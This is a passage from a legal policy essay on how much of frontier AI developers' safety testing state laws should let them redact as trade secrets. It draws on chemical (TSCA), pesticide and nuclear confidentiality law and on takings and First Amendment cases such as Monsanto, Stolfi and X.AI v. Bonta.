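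Duvall and Franz's economic argument was that a new chemical can cost millions of dollars to develop and that its maker often can't patent it. Competitors might never learn the chemical's name unless EPA published it, since some valuable chemicals are catalysts or intermediates that a laboratory might not detect in the finished product. Competitors can even infer from the existence of a safety study that someone expects a substance to sell. Duvall and Franz warned that companies would invent less, including fewer of the safer substitutes the public wants, or would move production abroad.

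The case for disclosure rests on what people can do with a study. Suppose a study reports that "a simple alcohol" damages the optic nerve. That could mean methanol, which can blind people, or ethanol, the alcohol in beer. A doctor can't tell whether the study applies to what a patient swallowed, and a town can't test its water for the substance. A toxicologist can't repeat the experiment or compare it with other work on the same chemical.

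A more specific generic name would help. Duvall and Franz proposed names that describe a chemical's structure, so that researchers could look up related compounds. Since 2016, TSCA has required any company that claims secrecy for a chemical's identity to provide a generic name that describes the structure "as specifically as practicable" without revealing the features that would help a competitor. But related compounds can have very different effects, as the two alcohols show.

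The 2016 amendments did not settle whether a chemical's real name is part of the study. The exception for manufacturing processes now covers molecular structures, but only those that would reveal a process. Supporters of disclosure can argue that this exception would be pointless if a chemical's structure were never part of a study. Companies can reply that a chemist can often infer from a structure how someone made the molecule, so the exception covers many names. The 2024 case did not depend on this question, although Edwards gave formulas as an example of information that pertains to evaluating a chemical's effects. The text seems to favor disclosure, except for names that reveal a process.

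### What a test score needs with it

An AI test score can be as hard to use as a study of an unnamed chemical. Suppose Wexcombe, the invented developer, reports that its model scored 12 percent on a weapons test. The testers gave the model one attempt at each question and left its refusals on. It scored 49 percent when they turned the refusals off, and 83 percent with search tools and ten attempts. All three figures are accurate, but a health agency that sees only the lowest will badly underestimate what the model can do.

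Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried, including the number of attempts, the tools, the hours of expert work and whether they trained the model further. They also need to know which safeguards were on, because a low score may show only that the model declined to answer. An attacker who gets past the safeguards will have the model that scored 49 or 83 percent. The company also has to state which version of the model it tested, since it may test the model in January and keep training it until March.

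These facts reveal little that a rival could use. A rival who learns that testers spent 400 hours and trained the model further still doesn't know what the training involved. The version is harder to disclose if the model is unreleased, because the version name may show which product family the model belongs to.

Under TSCA, EPA gives each secret chemical on its public inventory a random six-digit accession number, which people can use to refer to the chemical without knowing what it is. A regulator could give an unreleased model a similar code. Readers could then see that a test in January and a safeguard failure in June involved the same model, while rivals would learn nothing about its size or design. A code works better for an unreleased model than for a chemical, which people outside the company may need to identify in a product or a water supply. When the company releases the model,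 it should publish the name that goes with the code.

AI law should let companies withhold more of a safety study than TSCA does. Bergeson and colleagues point out that a chemical safety study can be valuable property. Companies spend millions of dollars on studies, share the costs under contracts that often forbid publication, and need the data to enter foreign markets. If EPA posts a full report, the owners can no longer charge others for using it. The paper suggests that EPA could keep the full study and publish a redacted version or a detailed summary, or let people read the study in a room where they can't copy it.

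Questions that test whether an AI model can help someone build weapons are expensive to write, and publishing them can make the test useless. The law should therefore require developers to disclose a test's results and conditions without making them publish the questions.

### Weighing each case

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses U.S. nuclear power plants, has more discretion over what to withhold. According to the current text of its rule 10 CFR 2.390 in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a company that wants to keep a document secret generally has to file an affidavit identifying the passages and giving its reasons. The 2019 text on LegalFix describes a policy of balancing competitive concerns against "the right of the public to be fully apprised" of the basis and effects of licensing and rulemaking decisions.

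A balancing rule can cover facts that no legislature thought to list. It also lets officials consider how much a company would lose from disclosure. A technique that rivals will probably discover next month deserves less protection than one that could give a company a two-year lead.

But the result depends heavily on the officials who do the weighing. In 2003 the NRC said that, under the predecessor rule, it did not release proprietary material "absent extraordinary circumstances." The procedure may be part of the reason, since it requires a sworn statement from the company but none from the people who would benefit from the document.

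The nuclear rule would also need adapting, because it concerns the public's right to understand a government decision, such as the grant of a license. The three state AI laws do not require a government license to release a model. A balancing rule for AI could instead be based on what the public needs to know to judge the developer's decision to release a model or use it internally.

A legislature can combine the two approaches. TSCA denies confidentiality to safety studies. It also requires EPA to disclose otherwise protected information when the agency determines that disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. EPA may not consider costs in making that determination.

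### What the three state laws allow

California, New York and Illinois have neither a category of safety information that may never be withheld nor a balancing test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following the same core template, and their redaction clauses match almost word for word. California allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

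The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 have the same grounds and duties.

The word "necessary" restricts developers less than it might appear to, because a redaction only has to be necessary to protect the secret, however badly a reader needs the passage. If the conditions of Wexcombe's weapons test are a trade secret, Wexcombe can publish the score of 12 percent and black out the conditions. A prosecutor might call the result materially misleading, which all three laws forbid. But Wexcombe would have a defense if it had acted reasonably and in good faith, and it would point out that the statute allowed the redaction.

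An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also allowed redactions to protect employee or customer privacy and to prevent the release of "confidential information" generally, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. The final text leaves out both grounds.

New York's new AI office can also consider additional publication requirements. The redaction clause applies to documents that developers publish under section 1421, while the office's power comes from section 1429. The office could therefore argue that the clause doesn't let developers redact a separate document that the office requires. Developers would probably contest this, so an amendment would be safer.

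In Illinois, the same redaction grounds apply to the yearly audit report. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the developer only has to send the state the redacted audit report.

All three clauses refer to the developer's own trade secrets. Martinez observes that a developer that wants to redact a supplier's secret may have to argue that some other law requires the redaction. Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures the law compels, but Martinez thinks this exception probably doesn't cover disclosures the law leaves to the developer's discretion. A list of facts that developers must publish would help, because the developer could show its supplier that it had no choice.

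### Hattingh's public-interest exception

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) criticized draft bills in the three states and Michigan two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. The article argued that a developer could comply with the law, redacting only genuine trade secrets, and still publish a safety plan that nobody could understand. Hattingh also expected companies to redact doubtful cases, since almost anything might be a trade secret and the drafts had no procedure for contesting a claim. Unlimited protection, Hattingh warned, would lead developers to expect secrecy, which could strengthen a constitutional challenge to stricter rules later.

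Hattingh proposed prohibiting trade secret redactions when disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the developer's methods of assessing and reducing them. A developer could still redact the same passage on another ground, such as public safety. The legislature could add specific rules where it knew what it wanted, such as exempting model weights or requiring enough detail about testing techniques for readers to judge whether the techniques were adequate.

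The developer would apply this test first. The developer would have to reveal a secret only if it concluded that the public needed the information, that it could not convey the point another way, and that no other ground for redaction applied. The state could then contest that decision.

Hattingh cites two precedents for this approach. A California statute exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania's regulation of storage tanks can require disclosure of public health and safety information even if it is a trade secret. But none of the three states included the proposed exception in its redaction clause. New York also dropped one of the safeguards that Hattingh had credited to the drafts, an express power for state officials to request the unredacted safety plan.

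### A secret that one sentence gives away

Hattingh gives the example of a new testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. Suppose Wexcombe discovers that training its model on a few thousand car-repair manuals brings out the model's laboratory skills about as well as three months of work by biologists. Anyone who reads that sentence can copy the method. The training also makes the chatbot better at technical support, which Wexcombe sells. Under the state laws, Wexcombe could redact the sentence and anything else that hinted at the manuals.

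Under Hattingh's exception, whether Wexcombe could keep the sentence secret would depend on what else it could publish. Suppose it had tried both methods on six earlier models. The scores were within two points of each other on five of them, but the new method's score was 20 points lower on the sixth. If Wexcombe published those comparisons, readers could judge how far to trust the new method without knowing how it works, so Wexcombe could withhold the sentence.

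Without comparisons, a low score would tell outsiders little, because the method might be bad at finding dangerous skills. Wexcombe would then have to reveal the method or also publish results from its old method. The exception would give Wexcombe a good reason to check its method before relying on it.

The phrase "reasonably inform the public" is less clear about who counts as the public. Most people would learn nothing useful from hearing about the manuals, but a biologist might realize at once that repair manuals can't bring out a skill such as judging whether a cell culture looks healthy. If the exception is meant to serve the biologist, Wexcombe may have to reveal the sentence after all. It would have to decide before publishing, without knowing whether the state would later disagree.

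The developers' best reply is that the exception penalizes whoever invents a better test. A rival that uses the old method loses nothing by describing it in full, because everyone already knows it. Wexcombe would have to give away a discovery it paid for and that also improves its products. Since the state laws do not require any particular test, Wexcombe could go back to the old method for weapons risks and use the manuals only to improve its chatbot. The public would then get a slower test, and perhaps fewer tests. Developers could add that a secure reviewer can read the sentence and report whether the method is sound.

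This is a strong argument for keeping the sentence secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the score, the model version, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place or the comparisons with the old test, because a rival can't copy the method from those. A legislature could put these facts on a fixed list that overrides any trade secret claim, and keep Hattingh's exception for important facts not on the list. It could also let a developer withhold a testing method if the developer publishes evidence of how well the method works and a secure reviewer confirms that evidence. Wexcombe could then keep quiet about the car-repair manuals, but it would have to publish the comparison in which its method fell 20 points short.

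## Keeping the disclosure duty lawful

If a state made Wexcombe publish the sentence about the car-repair manuals, Wexcombe could sue on two constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can be property. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. The AI developer xAI has raised both arguments against a California law on training data. In November 2026, a federal appeals court found that one of California's climate disclosure laws, and part of another, probably violate the First Amendment.

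### How publishing a secret can take property

When a government publishes a trade secret, the owner can still use the information but can no longer keep rivals from using it, which is what made the secret valuable. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment covers trade secrets if state law treats them as property.

A government that physically seizes property has to pay for it, whatever its reasons. When a rule only limits what owners can do with their property, courts usually weigh three factors, which come from a 1978 case about a plan to build an office tower over Grand Central Terminal:

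- **Economic harm.** The court compares the value the owner lost with the value that remains.
- **Character of the government action.** A physical invasion counts heavily against the government. A program that adjusts economic benefits and burdens for the common good counts much less.
- **Reasonable investment-backed expectations.** The court considers what the owner could fairly have counted on when it spent the money. A mere hope of secrecy is not enough.

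Companies would prefer the automatic rule because it would make a state pay for every trade secret it published, however urgent the reason. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to apply it in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). Judge Koh noted in the majority opinion that the Supreme Court had used the three factors in *Monsanto*, its only case on an alleged taking of trade secrets. A related rule, which requires payment when regulation wipes out a property's entire value, comes from cases about land. Even if that rule applied to trade secrets, an agency might release only part of a secret and leave much of its value intact.

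### Monsanto's three periods

A company must register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it across state lines, and the application includes the formula and data on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto challenged EPA's power to use and disclose the data it had submitted. Congress had changed the confidentiality rules twice, so the Supreme Court considered each period separately.

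Until 1972 the pesticide law did not mention disclosure. Monsanto pointed to the federal Trade Secrets Act, which punishes officials who release secrets without authority, but the Court did not read it as a guarantee to companies. Without "an express promise," a company in an industry that had long worried the public should have expected that the government might release safety data.

From 1972 to 1978, the law barred EPA from disclosing information that companies had marked as a trade secret. The Court held that releasing this data could be a taking, because it would break the statute's explicit assurance of confidentiality.

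The 1978 amendments let EPA disclose all health, safety and environmental data, even if it was a trade secret, but still protected information such as manufacturing processes. Companies that applied after that knew the terms and received a registration in exchange for their data. A company that rejected the terms could still sell its pesticide abroad. The Court held that this exchange was not a taking, as long as the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

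EPA could therefore release a rat study submitted in 1971 or 1979 without paying the company, but might owe money for releasing an identical study submitted in 1975. Even for the 1975 study, Monsanto could not get a court order to stop the release, because it could claim compensation from the government afterward.

The state AI laws currently resemble the middle period. They let developers redact trade secrets from published documents, and a developer that designs a test in 2026 can reasonably rely on that. If California later ordered companies to publish passages they had already redacted, the companies would have a strong claim. Their claim would be much weaker if the state announced the new duty first and applied it only to later tests.

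### Making rivals pay for the data

Congress also addressed the unfairness of letting a competitor profit from someone else's safety studies. Under the pesticide law, a company that registers a new active ingredient generally gets ten years in which rivals can't rely on its data without permission. After those ten years, and for other studies, a rival may rely on the data if it offers to pay. The duty to pay ends 15 years after the original company submitted the study.

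The law sets no price. If the companies can't agree on one within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. EPA denies or cancels the registration of a rival that refuses to take part, while an original company that refuses loses its right to payment. A toxicologist can read a published study for free, but a manufacturer that uses it to get a registration must still pay the study's owner.

An AI law could apply this idea to testing methods. If Wexcombe had to publish its car-repair method, developers that used it in their own risk assessments over the next five years could owe Wexcombe a share of the development cost. This would largely answer the objection that disclosure penalizes whoever invents a better test.

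Payment would be harder to enforce for AI disclosures than under the pesticide scheme. A pesticide maker has to tell EPA which studies support its application, and EPA can keep its product off the market. An AI developer needs no license, and a rival could use Wexcombe's method privately to improve a chatbot without mentioning it in any filing. Illinois's auditors might notice, but they will audit only large developers. The pesticide law also bars EPA from knowingly giving the data to companies that sell pesticides abroad, but a public website can't screen out foreign rivals. Payment therefore works better for tests that companies share mainly to satisfy a regulator than for techniques that also improve products.

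### Tobacco companies won without a promise

A state can lose a challenge to a disclosure law even if it never promised secrecy, though *Monsanto* could suggest otherwise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which the federal appeals court in Boston decided in 2002, tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that required them to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if health officials found a reasonable scientific basis for thinking this could reduce risks to public health. The companies won, although Massachusetts had never promised to keep the lists secret.

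Judge Torruella's lead opinion found that the companies could reasonably rely on the long history of legal protection for trade secrets. The federal government already collected information on cigarette ingredients, but in a form that did not identify the company or brand. The opinion also did not accept that permission to keep selling a lawful product was a benefit like a pesticide registration. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion's findings on the other two factors. The opinion found that the economic harm was "potentially tremendous," because the ingredient lists would make it much easier to copy a brand, and that a state that destroys valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect."

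The judges in the majority did not all share this reasoning, which limits the case's force, but a legislature should take the point about benefits seriously. It is unclear how a smoker would use a ranked list of flavorings, whereas a DNA supplier that learns a model scored 83 percent on a weapons test can tighten its screening the same day. A state that records who will use each required fact, and for what decision, will have better evidence of the benefits than Massachusetts did.

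The Oregon law in *Stolfi* fared better. It requires drug companies to report information about large price increases to a state agency, which posts it online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims, according to their trade association, PhRMA, and the agency had never released any of the information they claimed as trade secrets. PhRMA argued that any such release would be a taking.

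Koh rejected the takings claim on all three factors. Drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon's trade secret law had allowed disclosure in the public interest since 1987, so they could not count on absolute secrecy. The economic harm would depend on how much the agency released. The agency also had to decide that the public interest required disclosure before it released anything. Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed, relying on Oregon's long-standing exception. Because PhRMA had challenged every possible release, a company could still sue over a particular one.

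Frontier AI developers have a better argument than drug companies on expectations because they have no comparable history of regulation and don't need government approval to sell their product. Koh herself acknowledged some support for the view that access to a market isn't a government benefit. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell part of a crop as compensation for handing over the rest. But the Court distinguished that from a law requiring sellers of hazardous substances to disclose the hazards, and a state could argue that a model that gives expert help with weapons is similarly hazardous.

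The Supreme Court may revisit the question. PhRMA (2026) has asked it to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations of keeping their trade secrets. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case. A ruling for PhRMA would be less of a threat to an AI law that relies on clear advance notice than to one that relies on the industry's regulatory history.

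### X.AI v. Bonta

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and how the company cleaned the data. The duty took effect on January 1, 2026, but covers models released since January 2022. LawAI points out that the law has no exception for trade secrets.

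xAI sued on December 29, 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. xAI argued that rivals could use the sources, sizes and cleaning methods to find gaps in their own training data. It also said that it had begun investing in its datasets in early 2023, about a year before the bill existed.

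Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal found the takings claim too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between datasets matter competitively but conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its data was unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal also rejected the argument that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

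California's law may still be vulnerable to a trade secret challenge. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so a developer that described a particular secret to the court under seal might do better. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the law's reach back to 2022 would help such a developer, because companies had less warning.

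Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose any of its trade secrets. But a summary vague enough to be safe in court may be no more useful to copyright holders than the European template. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

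SB 53 is less exposed to a takings claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. A list of facts that developers must publish even if they are trade secrets would remove some of the protection against such a claim, which is another reason to keep testing methods off the list.

### The compelled-speech objection

A company can challenge a disclosure law on free speech grounds even if the law doesn't require it to reveal secrets. How hard the law is to defend depends largely on the kind of speech it compels. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates the content of someone's speech, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. For commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial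 interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Courts are even more lenient when the law requires only factual and uncontroversial commercial information.

The judges in *Stolfi* disagreed about how much of the required drug-pricing information was commercial speech. Koh thought all of it was, because it concerned particular products on the market. Bea agreed about prices and sales revenue, but not about a company's explanation of why it had raised a price. He wrote that someone buying a pickup truck would not expect the dealer to disclose management's forecasts of tariffs. While the appeal was pending, Oregon changed its regulation to make these explanations voluntary, although the statute still requires companies to report the factors behind an increase.

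Who receives the information also matters. partoftheappeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* reads *Stolfi* as applying strict scrutiny to companies' reports to the government only if the companies must express a political or ideological view. Bernal treated AB 2013 differently because companies post the summaries themselves. That would normally have meant strict scrutiny, but Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, since it helps people choose between AI products. Bernal found it hard to believe the argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from a training data summary. But there was too little evidence to show whether the law demanded more than necessary. According to the order as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing," but an injunction requires a likelihood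 of prevailing.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech," as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28.

### Emissions figures and climate risk reports

Nine days before that hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

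| What companies must disclose | Ninth Circuit's ruling, November 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emissions from sources the company owns or controls (Scope 1) | Declined to block |
| Emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2) | Declined to block |
| Indirect emissions from sources it does not control, such as suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | Likely violates the First Amendment |
| A report every two years on climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Likely violates the First Amendment |

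At the January hearing, the judges explored the difference between standardized factual data and narrative that depends on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. The result mostly fits that distinction. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that challenged SB 261, describes the reports the law requires as containing speculative risk analyses and policy views. Scope 3 is harder to classify because it also produces a figure. But a company has to estimate what thousands of suppliers and customers do, whereas it can meter its own boilers.

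A catastrophic-risk assessment contains both kinds of material. Wexcombe's score of 83 percent, with search tools and ten attempts per question, measures its own product and resembles an emissions figure. A statement that the model poses "a low risk of enabling a biological attack" is closer to a climate risk report, since it depends on predictions about attackers and on how much risk Wexcombe considers low. Putting a number on the prediction would change little, because an estimate that the model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percent still depends, like a Scope 3 emissions figure, on people the company doesn't control.

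The state would have a better argument for the AI summaries than for SB 261. Business groups objected that the climate disclosures had no connection to any product or sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). A transparency report describes a particular model, often one that people can buy. The frontier AI framework has a looser connection to any sale, but much of it states facts about what the company does, such as which tests it runs before a release. The commercial speech argument is weakest for models that a company uses only internally, because they have no customers. Summaries about those models go only to the government, which should help the state under *Stolfi*.

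Developers could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) against a disclosure duty. In that case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The companies had to give these assessments to the state on request, so sending a report to officials does not guarantee lenient treatment by courts. But that rule made companies judge which lawful content was bad for children, whereas a biologist can test whether a model can correctly explain a step in making a pathogen.

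### Drafting choices

A legislature should promise only as much secrecy as it intends to keep. If it might want to publish test results later, it should say so in the confidentiality clause from the start, and agency forms and guidance should match. If an agency states on a form that "all submissions will remain confidential", developers could have an argument like Monsanto's. A developer might also argue that the state laws' public-records exemptions are a promise of confidentiality. A clause that reserves the power to release specified safety facts would make that claim harder to sustain.

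New duties should apply to tests that companies run after the law passes, with enough notice for them to change their plans. This would leave out earlier tests of models that are already in use and may be dangerous. For those models, the state can require a new test under the new terms instead of ordering companies to publish old documents. It can also provide a way to claim compensation if a court finds that a disclosure was a taking, which would weaken the case for an injunction.

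The public document should consist of facts about the company's own models and conduct. A requirement to "state the highest score, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place" is easier to defend than one to "explain why the risk is acceptable." Regulators still need that explanation, since it shows whether the company has thought about the danger, but they can collect it in a separate report to the government. Each item should have its own subsection, with a clause that preserves the rest if a court strikes one down. In *Stolfi*, the trial judge invalidated Oregon's entire list of reporting requirements after PhRMA had argued against only one of them, partly because the state waited too long to raise the issue of separating them.

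Before releasing information that a company claims as a trade secret, the agency should tell the company which passage it plans to publish and why, and give it a chance to respond. xAI complained that AB 2013 gave it no way to designate information as confidential, and contrasted this with laws that require a decision in each case. Ten working days would give the company time to ask a court to intervene, though the period should be shorter when lives are at risk. The company's response could also lead to a better disclosure, because the company could offer a substitute, such as Wexcombe's comparison of its two testing methods.

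## Making companies justify secrecy claims and checking them

Notice before release matters only if an agency is considering release, and the redaction clauses in the three state laws don't require any agency to consider it. Developers choose their own redactions, and the clauses don't require them to send the state evidence that a passage is a trade secret or require an official to check the claim.

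Under the federal chemicals law, TSCA, EPA took companies' confidentiality claims on trust in much the same way from 1976 until 2016. Congress then required companies to justify most of these claims when filing them, and required EPA to review many of them. EPA's record since then gives a fair idea of how much these reviews catch and how quickly they can fall behind.

### Forty years of nearly free claims

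Before 2016, a company could usually claim confidentiality just by marking a passage. It seldom had to give a reason, and the claim did not expire. New chemicals were an exception. Edwards explains that a company that had kept a chemical's identity secret before selling it had to renew the claim and give reasons once sales began. For most other information, EPA had to pick out a doubtful claim and ask the company to defend it.

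EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained something the company claimed as confidential (*Chemical Regulation*, 2005). EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The report also cites a 1992 EPA study of 351 health and safety studies that companies had submitted as confidential. EPA challenged the claims on 77 of them, and the company amended its claim every time.

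Companies must also notify EPA when they learn that a chemical may present a substantial risk. In *Off the Books*, the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, found that more than half of the notices from the first eight months of 2009 concealed the chemical's identity.

A company that drops a claim as soon as someone asks about it probably didn't need the secrecy. EPA challenged the claims it doubted most, so the rest may have included a higher share of real secrets. But EPA made only 14 challenges a year, so companies had little reason to separate real secrets from everything else.

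### The 2018 file review

The new requirements took effect in June 2016. About 20 months later, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) asked EPA for the public files on some 70 new chemicals, most of which the agency had found unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. Schwarz and Denison report in *No justification* that only 19 of the 69 files EDF received included a document giving reasons for the secrecy claims. Companies had blacked out all or most of the text in 60 percent of the documents.

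The files contained 78 health and safety studies, which TSCA generally does not let companies keep secret. Companies had redacted 55 of them in full or in part and gave reasons for only six. Those six came from four files. In three of the files, the company said it was protecting the chemical's identity, and in the fourth it had redacted the reason.

Companies also redacted safety data sheets, even though these tell workers how to handle a chemical and what to do after a spill. Of the 19 companies that gave reasons for their claims, 17 had redacted the sheet. Eight of the 17 called it marketing and sales information, a category that companies don't have to justify, and five of those eight had redacted the whole sheet. Other explanations could have applied to almost any passage, such as one company's statement that disclosure "may provide a useful insight into the direction of our research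 activities."

EDF campaigns for disclosure, and this was a small set of files. Some of the missing justifications may have been in EPA's confidential records, and some partial redactions were probably lawful, since a company may hide manufacturing details even in a safety study. A completely blank study is much harder to defend. Schwarz and Denison concluded that EPA could not have given these claims even a cursory look. They also suspected that things had been just as bad before 2016, so the new, unenforced duty to give reasons had apparently changed little.

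### How a claim works now

The statute, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, sets out the main steps. EPA (2023) added the details in a rule that took effect that August.

A company must make its secrecy claim when it files the document. It certifies that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals couldn't readily discover the information by reverse engineering. It then explains how the harm would come about and why it is probable, not merely possible. It also states whether the information appears in a patent, an advertisement or a government file, and whether an agency or court has already ruled on it. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret may also have to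 certify that it searched the internet and found no sign that anyone was making or importing the chemical commercially in the United States.

EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* says that a company can't justify a confidentiality claim merely by asserting that it would lose competitive advantage. The company may give one explanation for a group of similar items, such as all the information that would reveal its name.

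Companies don't have to justify secrecy claims at filing for some categories of information, including manufacturing processes, sales information, suppliers and customers, the exact composition of mixtures, and production volumes. Most of this information is sensitive, so the exemption saves time, but companies can also avoid justifying a claim by putting it under an exempt label, as happened with the safety data sheets. The 2023 rule therefore requires a detailed explanation from any company that asserts an exemption EPA's form doesn't already recognize. An AI law that exempted "training methods" would need the same requirement.

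The company also supplies a public copy with only the confidential parts removed. If this copy is blank or the reasons are missing, EPA can put the filing on hold for up to ten business days while the company fixes it. The hold also suspends the time limit for any review of the underlying filing, so a company that wants permission to make a new chemical delays its own product by filing a sloppy claim. The state AI laws can't create that incentive because developers don't need permission to release a model.

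EPA then has 90 days to decide the claims it must review. These include all secrecy claims for the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least a quarter of other claims outside the exempt categories. To choose that quarter, EPA generally reviews every nonexempt claim in every fourth filing it receives.

If EPA denies a claim, it must give the company written reasons and 30 days' notice before releasing the information. The company can use that time to sue in federal district court. EPA can publish the information if the company doesn't sue in time, or if the court refuses to block the release. EPA considered letting companies formally ask it to reconsider a denial, but dropped the idea after some commenters called the process biased and open-ended. It would mostly have added delay, because the same officials would have heard the appeal.

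The court that upheld most of the 2023 rule struck down the part that let a buyer's silence waive a manufacturer's secrecy claim. Companies that buy a secret chemical often know it only by its six-digit code. Under EPA's rule, a buyer that reported using the chemical had to claim and justify secrecy for an identity it did not know, or the manufacturer would lose its protection. The same problem could arise in AI if a business customer reports an incident involving Wexcombe's model. Wexcombe should get the chance to make its own claim about what the report reveals.

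Edwards also upheld a gap that an AI law should avoid. A company that claims secrecy for a chemical before selling it doesn't have to justify the claim, and the claim can stay unreviewed after sales begin until the company next reports on the chemical or something else triggers a review. An AI developer might likewise file its most important test results before releasing a model. The law should require the developer to justify those redactions again on the day of release.

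### What EPA's reviews have found

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers 25,027 cases received between June 2016 and April 1, 2025. EPA had decided 10,693 of them, approving every claim it reviewed in 61 percent, denying every claim in 28 percent and reaching a split decision in 11 percent. It had closed another 6,814 without a decision, mostly because the claims were exempt or didn't need one. About 7,500 cases were still open.

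The table lists these figures alongside earlier ones from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* and from EPA's 2020 and 2024 counts.

| Cases received from June 2016 to | Subject to review | Approved in full | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25, 2019 | 5,069 | 523 | 5 |
| June 15, 2020 | 6,583 | 882 | 602 |
| October 1, 2024 | 23,079 | 6,333 | 2,846 |
| April 1, 2025 | 25,027 | 6,483 | 3,042 |

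In the first three years, EPA approved almost everything. In the fourth it denied 597 cases in full and approved 359. Stricter officials or a change in the kinds of claims could have caused that swing. EPA seems to have been stricter still in the most recent six months, when it approved only 150 of 464 cases in full. Since August 2021, EPA has counted each chemical in a joint filing as a separate case, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the first two. EPA also sometimes corrects earlier figures, so these differences are approximate.

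EPA denied at least part of the company's claim in about four of every ten cases it decided, even though the companies had certified that their claims were justified. Under the old system, nobody would have caught those claims unless EPA happened to choose them for review. A denial does not prove that a company invented a secret, because EPA can also deny a claim that the company explained badly or never sent reasons for.

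EPA also has a backlog. In those same six months, it received 1,948 cases and closed 1,437, including the ones that needed no decision. Some of the open cases belong to a separate review of older chemicals' identities. EPA had extended the deadline for that review from February 2024 to February 2026. Technical faults also slowed the review, and in 2024 EPA sent out final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals.

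A late decision doesn't cancel a secrecy claim, so the information stays secret while the claim is pending. The backlog therefore helps companies with weak claims without hurting those with strong ones.

### Expiry after ten years

Since 2016, most new claims last ten years. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To keep the secret, the company must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires and justify the claim again. EPA can extend the claim for up to ten years at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. Claims in the categories that need no justification don't expire.

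The first claims reached their ten-year limit in June 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that claims have begun to lapse. If a company doesn't apply for an extension in time, EPA may publish the information without further notice, according to the agency's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). The ten years for a chemical's identity run from the first approved claim for that chemical, so a company that files later may get less than ten years. Bergeson & Campbell's *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation* reports that EPA released its first list of expiring claims on April 24 and planned to update it monthly. The agency has also launched an online tool for extension requests, according to *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*.

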